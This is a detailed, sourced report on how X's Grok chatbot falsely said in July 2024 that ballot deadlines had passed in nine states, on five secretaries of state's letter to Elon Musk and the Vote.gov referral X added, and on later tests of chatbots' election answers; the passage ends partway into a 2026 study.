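# Grok's false ballot-deadline answers and the five secretaries of state who wrote to Elon Musk, 2024

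## What Grok said about ballot deadlines, and why it was false

On 21 July 2024 President Joe Biden ended his re-election campaign and endorsed his vice president, Kamala Harris. Within hours Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, was telling users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, when it had not passed in any of them. Many people took the answer to mean that Harris could not replace Biden on the ballot in those states, and on 5 August five secretaries of state wrote to Musk about it.

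Each US state prints its own ballot under its own law, and in most states the secretary of state oversees the process (in Pennsylvania, the Secretary of the Commonwealth). A ballot deadline here means the date by which a party must give a state the names of its nominees for president and vice president. Minnesota sets that date by counting back from election day, Michigan by counting forward from the party conventions, and Indiana by fixing a Tuesday in September. These deadlines are easy to get wrong, but anyone can confirm one by calling the state office.

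Musk's company xAI makes Grok and had built it into X. In mid-2024 only people who paid for X's Premium or Premium+ plans could use it, and it carried a disclaimer telling them to verify its answers. Musk had promoted it as a "rebellious" chatbot that would answer questions other systems refused. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of CivAI, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, said in a Guardian article that the Taipei Times (2024) reprinted that Grok brings top posts from X into its answers, which can make them less accurate. On the night of 21 July, many of the posts about ballots were rumours.

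### The answer

Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, and four other secretaries of state quoted Grok's answer in their letter (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024): "The ballot deadline has passed for several states for the 2024 election." The answer continued with "Some of these states include" and a numbered list: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington.

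The quoted text mentions neither Harris nor Biden. Axios' *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* (2024) reported that the chatbot had told people Harris had missed the deadline in the nine states, which goes further than that text. *No, it is not too late to replace President Joe Biden's name* (2024), by the Indianapolis television station WTHR, was more careful and said the posts "implied" that Harris would be missing from the ballot.

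How strongly Grok's answer implied that Harris was too late to get on the ballot depended partly on the user's question. According to the Taipei Times, people asked Grok whether a new candidate still had time to get on the ballot. Danny Gallagher's Engadget article, *X's Grok chatbot is misleading voters about the presidential election* (2024), gives a plainer question, "Which states' presidential ballot deadlines have passed?" Grok's list of closed states was false in both cases, but as an answer to the first question it amounted to saying that Harris was too late in those states. As an answer to the second, it said only that the deadlines had passed, and readers had to infer what that meant for her.

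### Why there was nobody to replace

Biden was the presumptive nominee, meaning he had won enough delegates but the party had not yet nominated him. Voters in a Democratic primary technically choose delegates, who then choose the nominee. Jacobson and Sherman (2024), in *Joe Biden drops out, endorses Kamala Harris*, report about 4,000 regular delegates and more than 700 "superdelegates", who are party officers and elected officials. A candidate needs a majority. Delegates vote at the national convention, held in Chicago from 19 to 22 August in 2024, or in a virtual roll call beforehand.

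Biden had more than 99 per cent of the pledged delegates. Once he withdrew, they were free to vote for someone else, election lawyers told FactCheck.org in *Experts: Delegates Free to Pick Democratic Nominee* (2024). Biden's name was not yet on any November ballot, because states don't list a party's candidate until the party has named one. "The ballot line belongs to the Democratic Party," the New York University law professor Richard Pildes told Jacobson and Sherman. James Gardner, who teaches constitutional law at the University at Buffalo, told the fact-checker Ed Payne by email that the number of states that could lawfully exclude the eventual Democratic nominee was "zero" (*Biden CAN Be Replaced On Ballots As 2024 DNC Nominee*, 2024).

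Replacing Biden would have been more complicated if he had withdrawn later. Under an Indiana law that the state's election office sent to Payne, if a nominee withdraws after the party has certified the ticket, the original name stays on the ballot and votes for it count for the successor. Biden withdrew about a month before that law could have applied.

### The deadlines themselves

The second error was about dates. Within two days, reporters asked all nine states about them. The table uses the states' answers as reported in Payne and in Jindal and Sherman (2024), *Post says there are 9 states where Biden's name can't be removed*, a PolitiFact fact-check. *State Laws Regarding Presidential Ballot Access for the General Election* (2024), a summary by the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS), gives the legal basis for most of the dates.

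| State | Deadline in 2024 | Days left on 21 July | How the state sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 23 August | 33 | 74 days before the election |
| Indiana | 10 September, noon | 51 | Second Tuesday in September |
| Michigan | 26 August | 36 | One business day after the state or national convention, whichever is later |
| Minnesota | 26 August | 36 | 71 days before the election |
| New Mexico | 27 August | 37 | Date confirmed by the secretary of state |
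| Ohio | 1 September | 42 | 65 days before the election, for 2024 only |
| Pennsylvania | 27 August | 37 | State must give counties the candidates' names at least 70 days before the election |
| Texas | 26 August | 36 | 71 days before the election, or the first business day after the convention if later |
| Washington | 20 August | 30 | Third Tuesday in August; provisional names accepted |

The national convention ended on Thursday 22 August, but Michigan's date in the table is Monday the 26th because that was the next business day after the state Democratic Party's meeting on Saturday the 24th. Pennsylvania's date is a deadline for the state rather than the party. The ballot carries whomever the convention nominates, and 27 August is the last day for the Secretary of the Commonwealth to send the names to the counties.

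Confusing the parties' deadlines with those for independent candidates would explain Grok's answer for only four of the nine states. Independents have to file petitions, often well before the parties submit their candidates' names. According to the NASS summary, the petition deadline had passed in Texas (the second Monday in May), New Mexico (21 days after the June primary), Indiana (15 July) and Michigan (18 July, 110 days before the election). In Alabama, Minnesota, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington, even independents still had time to file.

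### Ohio, Alabama and Washington

Three of the nine states had a real deadline problem earlier in the year, which may be why they were on the list, though nobody has shown this.

Ohio law required parties to certify their candidates 90 days before the election, the earliest deadline of any state according to The Conversation. In 2024 that meant 7 August, twelve days before the Democratic convention opened. The rule dates from 2010, and 2016 is the only year since then in which both parties held their conventions in time for it. The New York Sun reported in *Biden Could Be Left Off Ohio General Election Ballot* (2024) that Frank LaRose, Ohio's secretary of state, wrote to the chair of the state Democratic Party that the party would have to move its convention or get an exemption from the legislature. The legislature met in special session and moved the deadline to 1 September for that year.

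Ohio's new law did not take effect until September. The Democratic National Committee gave this as a reason to hold its virtual roll call in early August, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *GOP threatened to sue over November ballot if Biden dropped out* (2024). Choosing a nominee that early would leave less room for a lawsuit over Ohio's deadline. On 16 July, when the roll call was still expected to nominate Biden, the election-law scholar Rick Hasen (2024) asked on the Election Law Blog whether the deadline justified it, and answered "Almost Certainly Not". The party went ahead with the roll call, by then to nominate Harris.

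Alabama's law had set a deadline of 15 August, also before the convention. Jindal and Sherman report that legislators voted in May to move the deadline to 23 August, and that the state House vote was unanimous. Washington did not change its law, which set a deadline of 20 August, the second day of the convention. The secretary of state's office said it would accept a letter from the national party naming its provisional nominee. Both parties had used such letters in 2020.

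Grok may have garbled real news about the deadlines in Ohio and Alabama, but even the old dates in those states were still ahead on 21 July. Someone who had read the spring headlines and missed the later fixes would have had reason to worry about the August deadlines, but not to think they had passed.

### Georgia, Nevada and Wisconsin

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a different claim about deadlines. In a June memo, Mike Howell, director of its Oversight Project, named Georgia, Nevada and Wisconsin as states where lawsuits might stop the Democrats from changing candidates. In late August, after the convention, Sellers (2024), in *As Dems Decry AI Over Ballot-Deadline 'Misinfo', 3 Key Battlegrounds May Still*, complained that the secretaries who wrote to Musk had ignored these three battleground states, and said Harris might still be ineligible there.

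None of the three states is among the nine Grok listed, so Grok's answer would have been just as wrong even if Howell had been right about all three.

Howell was wrong, though his reading of Wisconsin law had some basis. The state's rules say that a person who files nomination papers and qualifies for the ballot cannot withdraw, and the only exception is death. But Edward Foley, who directs the election law program at Ohio State University, told FactCheck.org that the rule did not apply because Biden had not been placed on Wisconsin's ballot. The applicable provision lets a party certify its candidates until the first Tuesday in September, which was September 3. Nevada had the same deadline. (The Associated Press reported that Nevada had no specific deadline, probably because the date is in a 2023 regulation rather than in the statute.) Neither the AP nor NASS found a date by which a major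 party had to name its candidate in Georgia. A spokesperson for Brad Raffensperger, the state's Republican secretary of state, called the claim "inaccurate" in Check Your Fact's *Have Democrats Missed The Deadline To Remove Biden From The Ballot* (2024).

Howell also argued that Biden and his party had already called Biden the nominee, so the Democrats now had two. Trey Grayson, a Republican and former secretary of state of Kentucky, had answered this in July. "Someone calling themselves the nominee doesn't make them the nominee," he said in the ABC News report, adding that Donald Trump had also called himself the nominee before his own convention. By late August Howell was telling Sellers he wondered "why no one with standing is suing". In November Harris's name was on the ballot in all fifty states.

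### How the claim spread

Rumours about missed deadlines were on X three weeks before Biden withdrew. The Birdwatch Archive (2024), a collection of the corrections that X users attach to one another's posts, includes a note from 30 June in which a user wrote that no state's deadline had passed. The user also wrote that the earliest deadline was Georgia's, on 9 July. That date, the second Tuesday in July, is listed in the NASS summary as Georgia's cutoff for independents and small parties, so the user had confused it with the deadline for major parties.

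Posts on 8 and 9 July said that Democrats had missed the deadline in Wisconsin, Georgia or Nevada. PolitiFact rated the Wisconsin claim false on 11 July (Karnopp, 2024, *Deadline has not passed in Wisconsin to replace Biden on the ballot*), and Check Your Fact rejected all three claims on 15 July. On the morning of 21 July, hours before Biden's announcement, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said on CNN that the Democrats had "legal hurdles in some of these states".

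Grok's list of nine states spread as a screenshot, which an Instagram user posted the same day. The caption, which Payne transcribed, said that in these states Biden's name could not be removed and nobody could be added. This was a much stronger claim than Grok had made. The caption also put the loss at more than 130 electoral votes, and the nine states did have 138 of the 538.

Few people paid for Grok, but anyone could see a screenshot of its answer, and the secretaries later put the audience in the millions. The disclaimer was missing from at least the Instagram post, which Payne quotes in full. Grok's name was still attached, which made the list look like a search result rather than another user's opinion.

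Officials answered quickly. All nine states told WTHR the claim was false, and New Mexico issued what it called a misinformation alert. The secretaries' association sent a message to X. Meta, which owns Instagram, flagged the post for fact-checking, and on 23 July Jindal and Sherman rated it false.

The source of Grok's list is only partly known. Gallagher, following up a report in the Minneapolis Star Tribune, wrote on 25 July that Grok cited a 21 July X post by the conservative pundit Evan Kilgore. The post carried no correction. In "Fun Mode", a setting for jokier replies, Grok repeated the error and the source, and advised would-be candidates to look for a write-in option or "travel back to before the deadlines passed". Another reply described the nine states as "twiddling their thumbs" now that Biden had dropped out.

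The evidence does not show whether the mistake began with Kilgore or with Grok. Kilgore may have posted the list first, and Grok may have picked it up as it does other popular posts. Or Kilgore may have taken the list from Grok, in which case the chatbot was later citing its own error. Gallagher gives the day of the post but not the hour, and does not say where Kilgore found the list. The Instagram screenshot, also from 21 July, shows Grok's answer without a source. The citation does show that four days after Biden's withdrawal, Grok was still basing its answer on one pundit's post, even though the states on the list had already said it was wrong.

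The claim was still circulating on 28 July, when another user's note in the Birdwatch Archive corrected a post on X, citing PolitiFact, Engadget and the Star Tribune. Grok kept giving the false answer until 31 July.

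## The letter to Musk

Steve Simon began publicly correcting the claim on 24 July, three days after Biden withdrew, without naming Grok. He issued a statement saying it was "not accurate" that ballots in Minnesota and several other states were final. Bierschbach (2024) reported the statement in the Minneapolis Star Tribune article *Secretary of State* without mentioning a chatbot. Neither major party had yet submitted its ticket to Minnesota, and the only presidential campaign to have filed there was that of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an independent.

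Simon later traced the claim to Grok, whose name was on the screenshots. In an undated interview with the Minneapolis radio station WCCO, which appears in Audacy's *Minnesota Secretary of State battles voter misinformation on social media*, he said Grok had generated the misinformation and that he found it "alarming" that X was letting it persist.

Simon's office also contacted X. He told the Star Tribune that the response was "the equivalent of a shoulder shrug", according to Newser's *As Requested, X Makes a Change on Election Answers* (2024). The Decoder's *X's Grok now sends users to vote.gov* (2024) repeats his remark to the Washington Post that the company was "dismissive and detached". X has not given its own account of the exchange. The secretaries said that Grok stopped giving the false answer on 31 July, but they did not explain what X had changed.

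How long X knew about the error is less clear than some of the coverage suggests. FOX 9's *MN Secretary of State, 4 others call on Elon Musk* (2024) quotes a 5 August press release in which Simon's office wrote that X's assistant had taken ten days to correct its mistake, "even after it learned" that its answer was false. The office used almost the same words later that month in its *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (2024). But the ten days run from Grok's first false answer on 21 July to the correction on 31 July, so the office's wording is accurate only if X knew about the mistake as soon as Grok made it.

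The secretaries worded the letter more carefully than the press release, although KARE 11, a Minneapolis television station, attributed the press release's wording to the letter. They wrote only that Grok had repeated the false information "for more than a week", and did not say when anyone told X. Engadget had reported the error by 25 July, so X left it in place for about six days after it was in the news, which is still slow but less than ten days.

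### The text of the letter

Simon sent the letter on Monday 5 August, on his office's letterhead, to Musk at X's address in San Francisco. It runs to about 400 words. The secretaries began by saying that the false information had affected their offices and "37 million constituents." That figure is close to the total population of the five states, including children, and doesn't measure how many people saw Grok's answer.

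The secretaries then quoted Grok's list of nine states and rejected it: "In all nine states the opposite is true." They wrote that the ballots were still open and that the upcoming deadlines left time to change the candidates for president and vice president. They listed no dates and did not mention Harris, but reporters named her. CNN's *Election officials urge Elon Musk to stop his AI chatbot* (2024), for instance, described the false information as being about her "supposed ineligibility".

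The secretaries acknowledged that only paying subscribers could use Grok and that it displayed an instruction to verify its answers. But they wrote that people had captured the false deadline answer and shared it in multiple posts, "reaching millions of people".

Nobody outside X can use the letter to check its figure of millions, because the secretaries did not identify the posts, say how many there were or explain how they had counted. A count of views could also overstate the number of people, since one person can see several posts or the same post twice. Rumours about missed deadlines had been on X since June, so a count of everything posted on the subject would include many posts unrelated to Grok. Millions is plausible for a claim about the biggest political story of the year, but it is the secretaries' estimate, and Axios was right to attribute it to them. Other outlets changed its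 meaning. Mediaite's *State Secretaries Demand Elon Musk ‘Immediately’ Fix AI Bot Grok* said the claim was "shared by millions", which would mean that far more people had seen it.

The secretaries conceded that "inaccuracies are to be expected for any AI products", especially chatbots built on large language models (systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it). This concession is unusual in a letter of complaint, but it fits what they wanted, which was for Grok to refer users to an official source. If chatbots will always make some mistakes, a promise from X to make Grok accurate would not be worth much, but a referral can help even when the chatbot's own answer is wrong.

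The secretaries held up ChatGPT as the example to follow. OpenAI had already set it up to send people with questions about US elections to CanIVote.org, the voting-information site of the National Association of Secretaries of State. Musk had launched Grok, according to Mediaite, as an "anti-woke" alternative to tools like ChatGPT. The secretaries also quoted a goal of Musk's that they hoped he would live up to. In November 2022, shortly after buying Twitter, he had posted that it needed to become "by far the most accurate source of information about the world".

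The letter ends with its one specific request, that X "immediately adopt a policy" of directing Grok users to CanIVote.org when they ask about US elections. CNN describes the site as a place to look up registration status and polling places, but the people Grok misled had asked about deadlines for candidates. They would probably have had to go on from CanIVote.org to a state election office, though that would still have been a better way to find the answer than a pundit's post.

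### What the secretaries did not demand

The secretaries cited no law and threatened no penalty. They did not ask how the error had happened or ask X to notify people who had already seen it.

The secretaries had little law to cite. Minnesota and Washington, for example, had passed laws on AI in elections, but both were about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Minnesota's law prohibits using a deepfake without the depicted person's permission to influence an election in the 90 days before the vote, as Simon explained in CyberScoop's *Despite challenges, Minnesota’s top election official is ‘an optimist’ heading into November*. Washington's requires disclosure on manipulated media and lets candidates sue over undisclosed deepfakes, according to KNKX's *A chatbot spread falsehood about WA elections* (2024). Neither law covers a wrong date in a text answer.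 The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that supported the secretaries' request, found that state legislatures had concentrated almost entirely on deepfakes. It also noted that federal law bans conspiracies to stop people voting, but the secretaries did not accuse X of misleading anyone on purpose.

They argued instead that platforms were responsible for their own errors. Simon told the Post that social media companies should "correct mistakes of their own making". On 6 August, in Issue One's podcast *High Turnout, Low Drama ft. Minnesota Secretary of State Steve Simon* (2024), he distinguished falsehoods that users post, which he granted are "tougher to police", from those a platform generates. Steve Hobbs, Washington's secretary of state, argued similarly in his office's *Secretary Hobbs warns voters about 2024 election misinformation* that platform owners had to stop "their own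 AI mechanisms" from generating false information.

The distinction is harder to apply to Grok than Simon implied, because Grok had cited a post by the pundit Evan Kilgore and may have been repeating a user's falsehood. But X had decided to let Grok turn popular posts into answers, and an answer looks more authoritative than the post behind it. An answer is also harder to correct, because X relies mainly on users' notes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Al Schmidt is putting pressure on Elon Musk to do more* (2024), and nobody could attach a note to a reply in someone else's chat with Grok.

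Hobbs told the Seattle television station KING 5 that Musk should "just simply follow the guidelines" of his own platform (*WA Sec. of State signs letter asking Elon Musk to crack down*). He did not say which guidelines he meant, and the secretaries cited none in their letter.

### Who signed and who did not

Four of the five signatories were Democrats: Simon, Hobbs, Jocelyn Benson of Michigan and Maggie Toulouse Oliver of New Mexico. The fifth, Pennsylvania Secretary of the Commonwealth Al Schmidt, was a Republican.

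Alabama, Indiana, Ohio and Texas were also on Grok's list, but their secretaries of state, all Republicans, did not sign. Fernando (2024) noted their absence in the Associated Press report *5 U.S. states push Elon Musk to fix Grok* but gave no reason. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama included in controversial Twitter (X) election misinformation claim* led with the local connection but had no comment from Alabama's secretary of state. The Decoder wrote that only four of the nine secretaries "agreed to sign", but five did. Its wording also implies that Simon asked all nine. He may have, but no other outlet reported it. The four who did not sign were not disputing the facts, since their states had already told WTHR that Grok's claim was false.

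Simon had succeeded Scott Schwab, a Kansas Republican, as president of the National Association of Secretaries of State in July. He signed the letter only as Minnesota's secretary of state, and he told CyberScoop in September that he tried never to seem to speak for other secretaries. Still, he was asking Musk to send users to a website run by the association he led. The site is a free public service, so he had nothing obvious to gain, but X might reasonably have preferred one unconnected to the people complaining.

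### Whether the letter was partisan

There were grounds for suspicion. Musk had endorsed Donald Trump before Biden withdrew, and he had created and was donating to America PAC, a pro-Trump political action committee. Benson's office was investigating the committee's collection of voter data, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Philadelphia. In a statement around the time of the letter, Hobbs criticised Musk for sharing a manipulated recording of Harris. If people believed Grok's mistake, it could hurt only the Democrats. Every Democrat among the nine secretaries signed the letter, but only one of the five Republicans did.

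Schmidt's signature is some, but not much, evidence against the suspicion. CNN called the group "bipartisan" and recalled that Schmidt had refused to support Trump's attempts to interfere with the 2020 results in Philadelphia. That refusal is to his credit as an election official, but it also made Trump's supporters unlikely to see him as one of their own, and a Democratic governor had appointed him.

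The content of the letter is better evidence, because the secretaries left out Trump, America PAC and the recording, and asked for a referral to a site that officials of both parties run. Simon told the Post that the signatories were "united by the goal of ensuring that voters get accurate information". He told CyberScoop that his office's policy was to correct false information about elections whoever had spread it: "We're kind of agnostic about the source." Any official would say this, but Simon's statement of 24 July supports it, because he corrected the claim without blaming Musk or X.

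Not all conservative media treated the letter as an attack. The Washington Examiner's *Secretaries of state accuse Musk chatbot of spreading election misinformation* reported it neutrally and added that other companies' chatbots had faced similar criticism. Party loyalty may help explain who signed, but it doesn't make the complaint less accurate. A Republican secretary could have sent the same letter about an error that hurt Trump.

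### How much harm the error could do

Grok was wrong about who could be on the ballot, which is less dangerous than being wrong about how to vote. Someone who believed the answer could still register, find the right polling place and turn up on the right day. The mistake would also become obvious once voters saw Harris's name on their ballots, which in Minnesota could happen from 20 September, when voting began.

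Until then, Grok's false answer could have discouraged Democrats or persuaded others that Harris was on the ballot illegally. Nobody has shown that it did either on any scale. Hobbs said in FOX 13 Seattle's *WA among multiple states calling on Elon Musk to crack down* that his office had so far received no complaints about deepfakes or AI-generated content.

The Brennan Center article that criticised Grok also described a more direct harm. America PAC's advertisements implied that people could register to vote through its website, but users in swing states reached a form that took their personal details, then a page that thanked them and gave no help with registering. Anyone who came away thinking they had registered might find out at the polling place that they could not vote. Grok's answer about ballot deadlines could not have prevented anyone from voting in that way.

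Simon was concerned about what Grok might get wrong next. He called the episode a "test case" and asked the Star Tribune, "What else are we going to see on Grok?" In the WCCO interview, he worried about false information that could keep people from voting. Other chatbots had already produced some. The Washington Examiner cited a February 2024 Associated Press report that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had directed voters to polling places that did not exist, and a Columbia University test of five models in which more than half of the answers were inaccurate. Grok was not one of the five, so Simon was inferring what it might do from its competitors' failures. That inference was reasonable, and it justified the letter better than the damage from the deadline error did. It also explains why the secretaries wanted a referral for every question about US elections, even though X had already corrected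 the answer about deadlines.

On the day of the letter, Simon's office told KARE 11 that X had confirmed receiving it. X did not respond to the Associated Press, and Desert Exposure, a New Mexico newspaper, reported that neither Musk nor the company had replied publicly. X answered Simon's office on 21 August.

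## How Grok was changed

According to the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, X's head of government affairs for the United States and Canada replied that the company had changed Grok to direct people to Vote.gov, the federal government's voting-information site, whenever their questions contained "election-related terms". Engadget's *X's Grok chatbot now directs election queries to Vote.gov* reports that when Simon's staff had earlier tried to contact X about the false answer, the response was "Busy now, please check back later".

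Grok began displaying a new message before its answers to election questions: "For accurate and up-to-date information about the 2024 U.S. Elections ..." (Fernando, 2024, *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot after states say it spread election*). The Minnesota office mentioned no change to how Grok produced its answers.

X had already corrected the false list of nine states on 31 July. That fixed one wrong answer, whereas the August message covered every election question X could recognise, including any that Grok was getting wrong without anyone having noticed. Gizmodo's *X Straightens Up Grok After Election Misinformation Warnings* conflated the two changes. It reported that Grok had been fixed on ballot deadlines, and concluded that things should be all right as long as Grok directed people to Vote.gov instead of making things up. But X had added the referral to Grok's answers without replacing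 them, so Grok could still make things up while directing people to Vote.gov.

xAI does not appear to have published any explanation of why Grok gave the false answer, and X did not respond to Fernando's request for comment. Without an explanation, nobody outside the two companies could tell whether X had fixed the cause in July or only blocked that particular list.

The phrase "election-related terms" suggests that X checked questions for certain words without trying to work out what the user wanted to know. If so, a question containing "ballot" or "election" would almost certainly have triggered the message. "Can Harris still replace Biden in Ohio?" contains neither word, so it would have triggered the message only if X's list included the candidates' names.

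### The secretaries' response

In a joint statement on 26 August, the five secretaries wrote that they appreciated "X's action to improve their platform" and hoped for more improvements. X had chosen Vote.gov over CanIVote.org, the site they had asked for, but they did not object and called both "trustworthy resources that can connect voters with their local election officials".

The secretaries advised voters to ask their local officials, who run all US elections, about who can vote, when and how. They treated both websites as ways to find the right office, whereas Gizmodo wrote that Vote.gov itself had the information people needed.

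The statement was friendlier than the rest of the Minnesota office's announcement, which again complained about X's delay. The secretaries had good reason to settle for most of what they had asked for, since the election was ten weeks away and they had no law to enforce.

### CanIVote.org and Vote.gov

CanIVote.org belonged to the secretaries' own association, and Vote.gov to the General Services Administration, a federal agency that manages many government websites. The Minnesota office named two partners for Vote.gov: the US Election Assistance Commission, a bipartisan agency that helps state and local officials run elections, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

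According to USAGov's *Get to know vote.gov* (2023), the EAC helped gather each state's deadlines and registration rules for the site, and CISA was going to help add material about election misinformation. The secretaries' association was also a vote.gov partner, so the site X picked was not a rival to the one the secretaries wanted.

Most users would have noticed little difference, since both sites lead people to their state's officials. Vote.gov was easier to recognise as official, because only government bodies can use a .gov address, and it offered 19 languages after a redesign, according to GSA's *Vote.gov makes it easier for voters to find trustworthy, official voting information*.

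The larger difference was who controlled them. State officials run CanIVote.org, while Vote.gov depends on federal agencies that a president can reorganise, and those agencies have changed considerably since 2024. 18F, a government technology team that had been helping the EAC with its web strategy, wrote that the commission was taking over management of Vote.gov from GSA. By January 2026 the site's home page listed the EAC as its only partner. CISA's spokesperson told Votebeat (2026), a non-profit news site about elections, that the agency "will not be functioning the way it was during the Biden Administration", but denied that it had stopped communicating with the states.

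Then, on 9 July 2026, Trump removed the EAC's three remaining commissioners. He fired the two Democrats by email and let the Republican, Christy McCormick, resign, Huseman (2026) reported in *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency*. The fourth commissioner had left in April. This left the EAC with no members and without the quorum it needs to take official action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC)*.

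Vote.gov stayed open through all this. Career staff could carry on the daily work of the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms*. That summer, the commission's home page still directed visitors to Vote.gov for registration information. There is no sign that the information became less accurate. Still, a chatbot company choosing a site today would have more reason to prefer CanIVote.org than X had in August 2024.

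### How ChatGPT's referral worked

ChatGPT's referral covered fewer questions about US elections than the secretaries implied in their letter. When OpenAI (2024) announced its partnership with the secretaries' association in January of that year, it promised the referral only for "certain procedural election related questions", and gave the example of where to vote.

A question about a party's deadline for naming its nominee is about candidates, so it may well have fallen outside OpenAI's category. Grok's message would probably have appeared, because it needed only an election-related term. For the July error, which started the affair, X's design was therefore arguably better than the one the secretaries recommended.

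OpenAI matched the site to the question better than X, whose notice mentioned only Vote.gov, whatever the user asked. From 5 November, ChatGPT answered questions about election results with a message encouraging users to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters, or their state or local election board. For the European Parliament election earlier that year, OpenAI had directed users to the Parliament's own voting site.

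| | Grok from August 2024 | ChatGPT in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Site for voting questions | Vote.gov | CanIVote.org |
| Who ran the site | Federal government | National Association of Secretaries of State |
| What triggered the referral | Election-related terms in the question | Specific questions about voting, such as where or how to vote |
| Chatbot's own answer | Followed the message | OpenAI did not specify |
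| Questions about results | Vote.gov | News sources and election boards, from 5 November |

OpenAI reported that about 1 million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org in the month before the election, and that about 2 million carried the message about results on election day and the day after. One person could account for several of these responses. OpenAI did not report how many voting questions ChatGPT had answered without a referral, or how many people visited the site, so the counts don't establish how reliably the referral appeared or whether it helped.

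For the 2026 midterms, OpenAI instead partnered with the non-profit Democracy Works to display information about voting and registration, according to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026).

### A question in September

On 5 September 2024, Indiana was the only one of the nine states on Grok's July list whose ballot deadline had not passed. The parties there had until noon on 10 September.

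Grok first displays the message about Vote.gov, which links to the official site but gives no date. If the user follows the link and selects Indiana, Vote.gov explains how to register and links to the state's election website. GSA wrote that Vote.gov has no information about specific candidates. The deadlines that matter on a registration site are for voters, so a user in a hurry could easily mistake Indiana's registration deadline for its ballot deadline. To get the right answer, the user would have to look up the rules for parties on the state's election website or phone the election office.

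X's message gives general advice before Grok's answer. A user who ignores the advice loses nothing if the answer is correct. But if Grok wrongly says that the deadline has passed, the user sees a specific, confident reply with no warning that this particular answer is false. X can't provide such a warning because it doesn't know in advance which answers Grok will get wrong. Grok's older disclaimer does tell users to verify what they read. A careful user will do so, but someone who only wanted a quick answer may not.

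Five days later the same answer would be true, because after noon on 10 September the deadline had passed in all nine states. But the Democrats had met it and Harris was on the ballot, so a user who took "the deadline has passed" to mean that she was too late would be wrong. Checking the date on an official website would not reveal the mistake, and might make the user more confident.

If a user posts a screenshot of Grok's wrong answer, anyone can crop out the referral message at the top, perhaps only to make the answer fit on a phone screen. People who see the cropped picture get the false answer without the referral. If the message stays in, viewers can at least read the address and type it in.

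The weakest point of the change is that the Vote.gov referral is easy to crop out of a screenshot, which is how Grok's July answer had spread. The CanIVote.org referral the secretaries asked for would have had the same weakness, as did ChatGPT's referral.

### Images of candidates

The message did not affect Grok's image generator, which X had added in August. Fernando reported that people were flooding X with fake pictures of Harris and Trump. The generator used Flux, a model from the German startup Black Forest Labs, according to GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?*. Grok reportedly refused to produce nudity, but X had not published the full rules.

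Some of the pictures were obvious fakes, such as those of Trump and Harris eating ice cream in bathing suits. GZERO Media was more worried about AI-generated pictures that would be harder to detect. A link to Vote.gov does little to counter those, because the site covers registration and voting, not whether a picture of a candidate is real.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by having ChatGPT refuse requests for images of Trump, Harris, Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates. It estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 of these requests in the month before election day. X could have done the same, but the secretaries had not asked it to. Engadget mentioned the images when it called X's update "a start", which seems fair.

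### Grok on election night

On 5 November, the technology news site TechCrunch asked Grok who had won in several battleground states. Grok named Trump as the winner in Ohio and North Carolina before either state had finished counting votes, according to Inside Telecom's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Spreads US Election Results Misinformation*. Grok's answer about Ohio cited web searches and social media posts as its sources. Inside Telecom suggested that Grok may have picked up results from earlier elections.

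Trump later won both states, so Grok's premature answers turned out to be right. But Grok had no sound basis for them at the time, and it could have named the wrong winner in a closer state just as confidently. ChatGPT referred users who asked the same kind of question to the Associated Press and Reuters, and chatbots from Meta and Perplexity also avoided declaring winners early.

Grok advised users to check its answers against authoritative sources like Vote.gov. Vote.gov was the wrong place to send people who asked who was ahead in Ohio, because it had no information about specific candidates. X had written one message for all election questions, and it did not fit the question people were most likely to ask on election night.

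OpenAI's referral to CanIVote.org, which the secretaries admired, did not guarantee good answers from ChatGPT either. On 4 and 5 November, Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* tested five AI products, not including Grok, on five debunked election rumours, including one that voting machines in Kentucky would not let people select Trump's name. ChatGPT did worst. It asked for more details and did not identify any of the five rumours as false. Perplexity debunked all five, while Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI each debunked four. Google's search engine gave no AI answers to the election questions. The sample was small, and the rumours were not questions about how to vote, so OpenAI had never promised to refer them to CanIVote.org.

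Between the change in August and the election, nobody seems to have published a test of Grok's answers about deadlines or voting rules, the kind of question it had got wrong in July. TechCrunch asked about election results, and Proof News did not test Grok.

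## How well chatbots answer voting questions in 2026

Chatbots answered voting questions far more accurately in 2026 than in early 2024. Grok's answers were still wrong, outdated or incomplete about a third of the time, though when users repeated election rumours, it was good at referring them to reliable sources.

The baseline is an early-2024 test at Columbia University, which covered five models but not Grok. AI Democracy Projects (2024), a collaboration between Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study, had experts, including election officials, put 26 questions to each model and rate the 130 answers. About half of the answers were rated inaccurate by a majority of the testers, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, and the testers rated more than a third incomplete or harmful. Meta's Llama 2 said Californians could vote by text message, which no state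 allows. In an exchange reported by Fortune (2024), Google's Gemini replied, "There is no voting precinct in the United States with the code 19121," although 19121 is a Philadelphia postcode.

### Grok's answers in June 2026

The best evidence on Grok comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism. The researchers asked six chatbots 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. The states included Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania, whose secretaries of state had signed the letter to Musk, and Ohio and Texas, which were also on Grok's false list.

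For each state, 15 of the questions were ordinary questions about topics such as registration, identification and voting by mail. The other five were leading questions based on false or disputed claims. None of the questions was about a party's deadline for naming its candidates, so the study does not show whether Grok would now answer the July 2024 question correctly.

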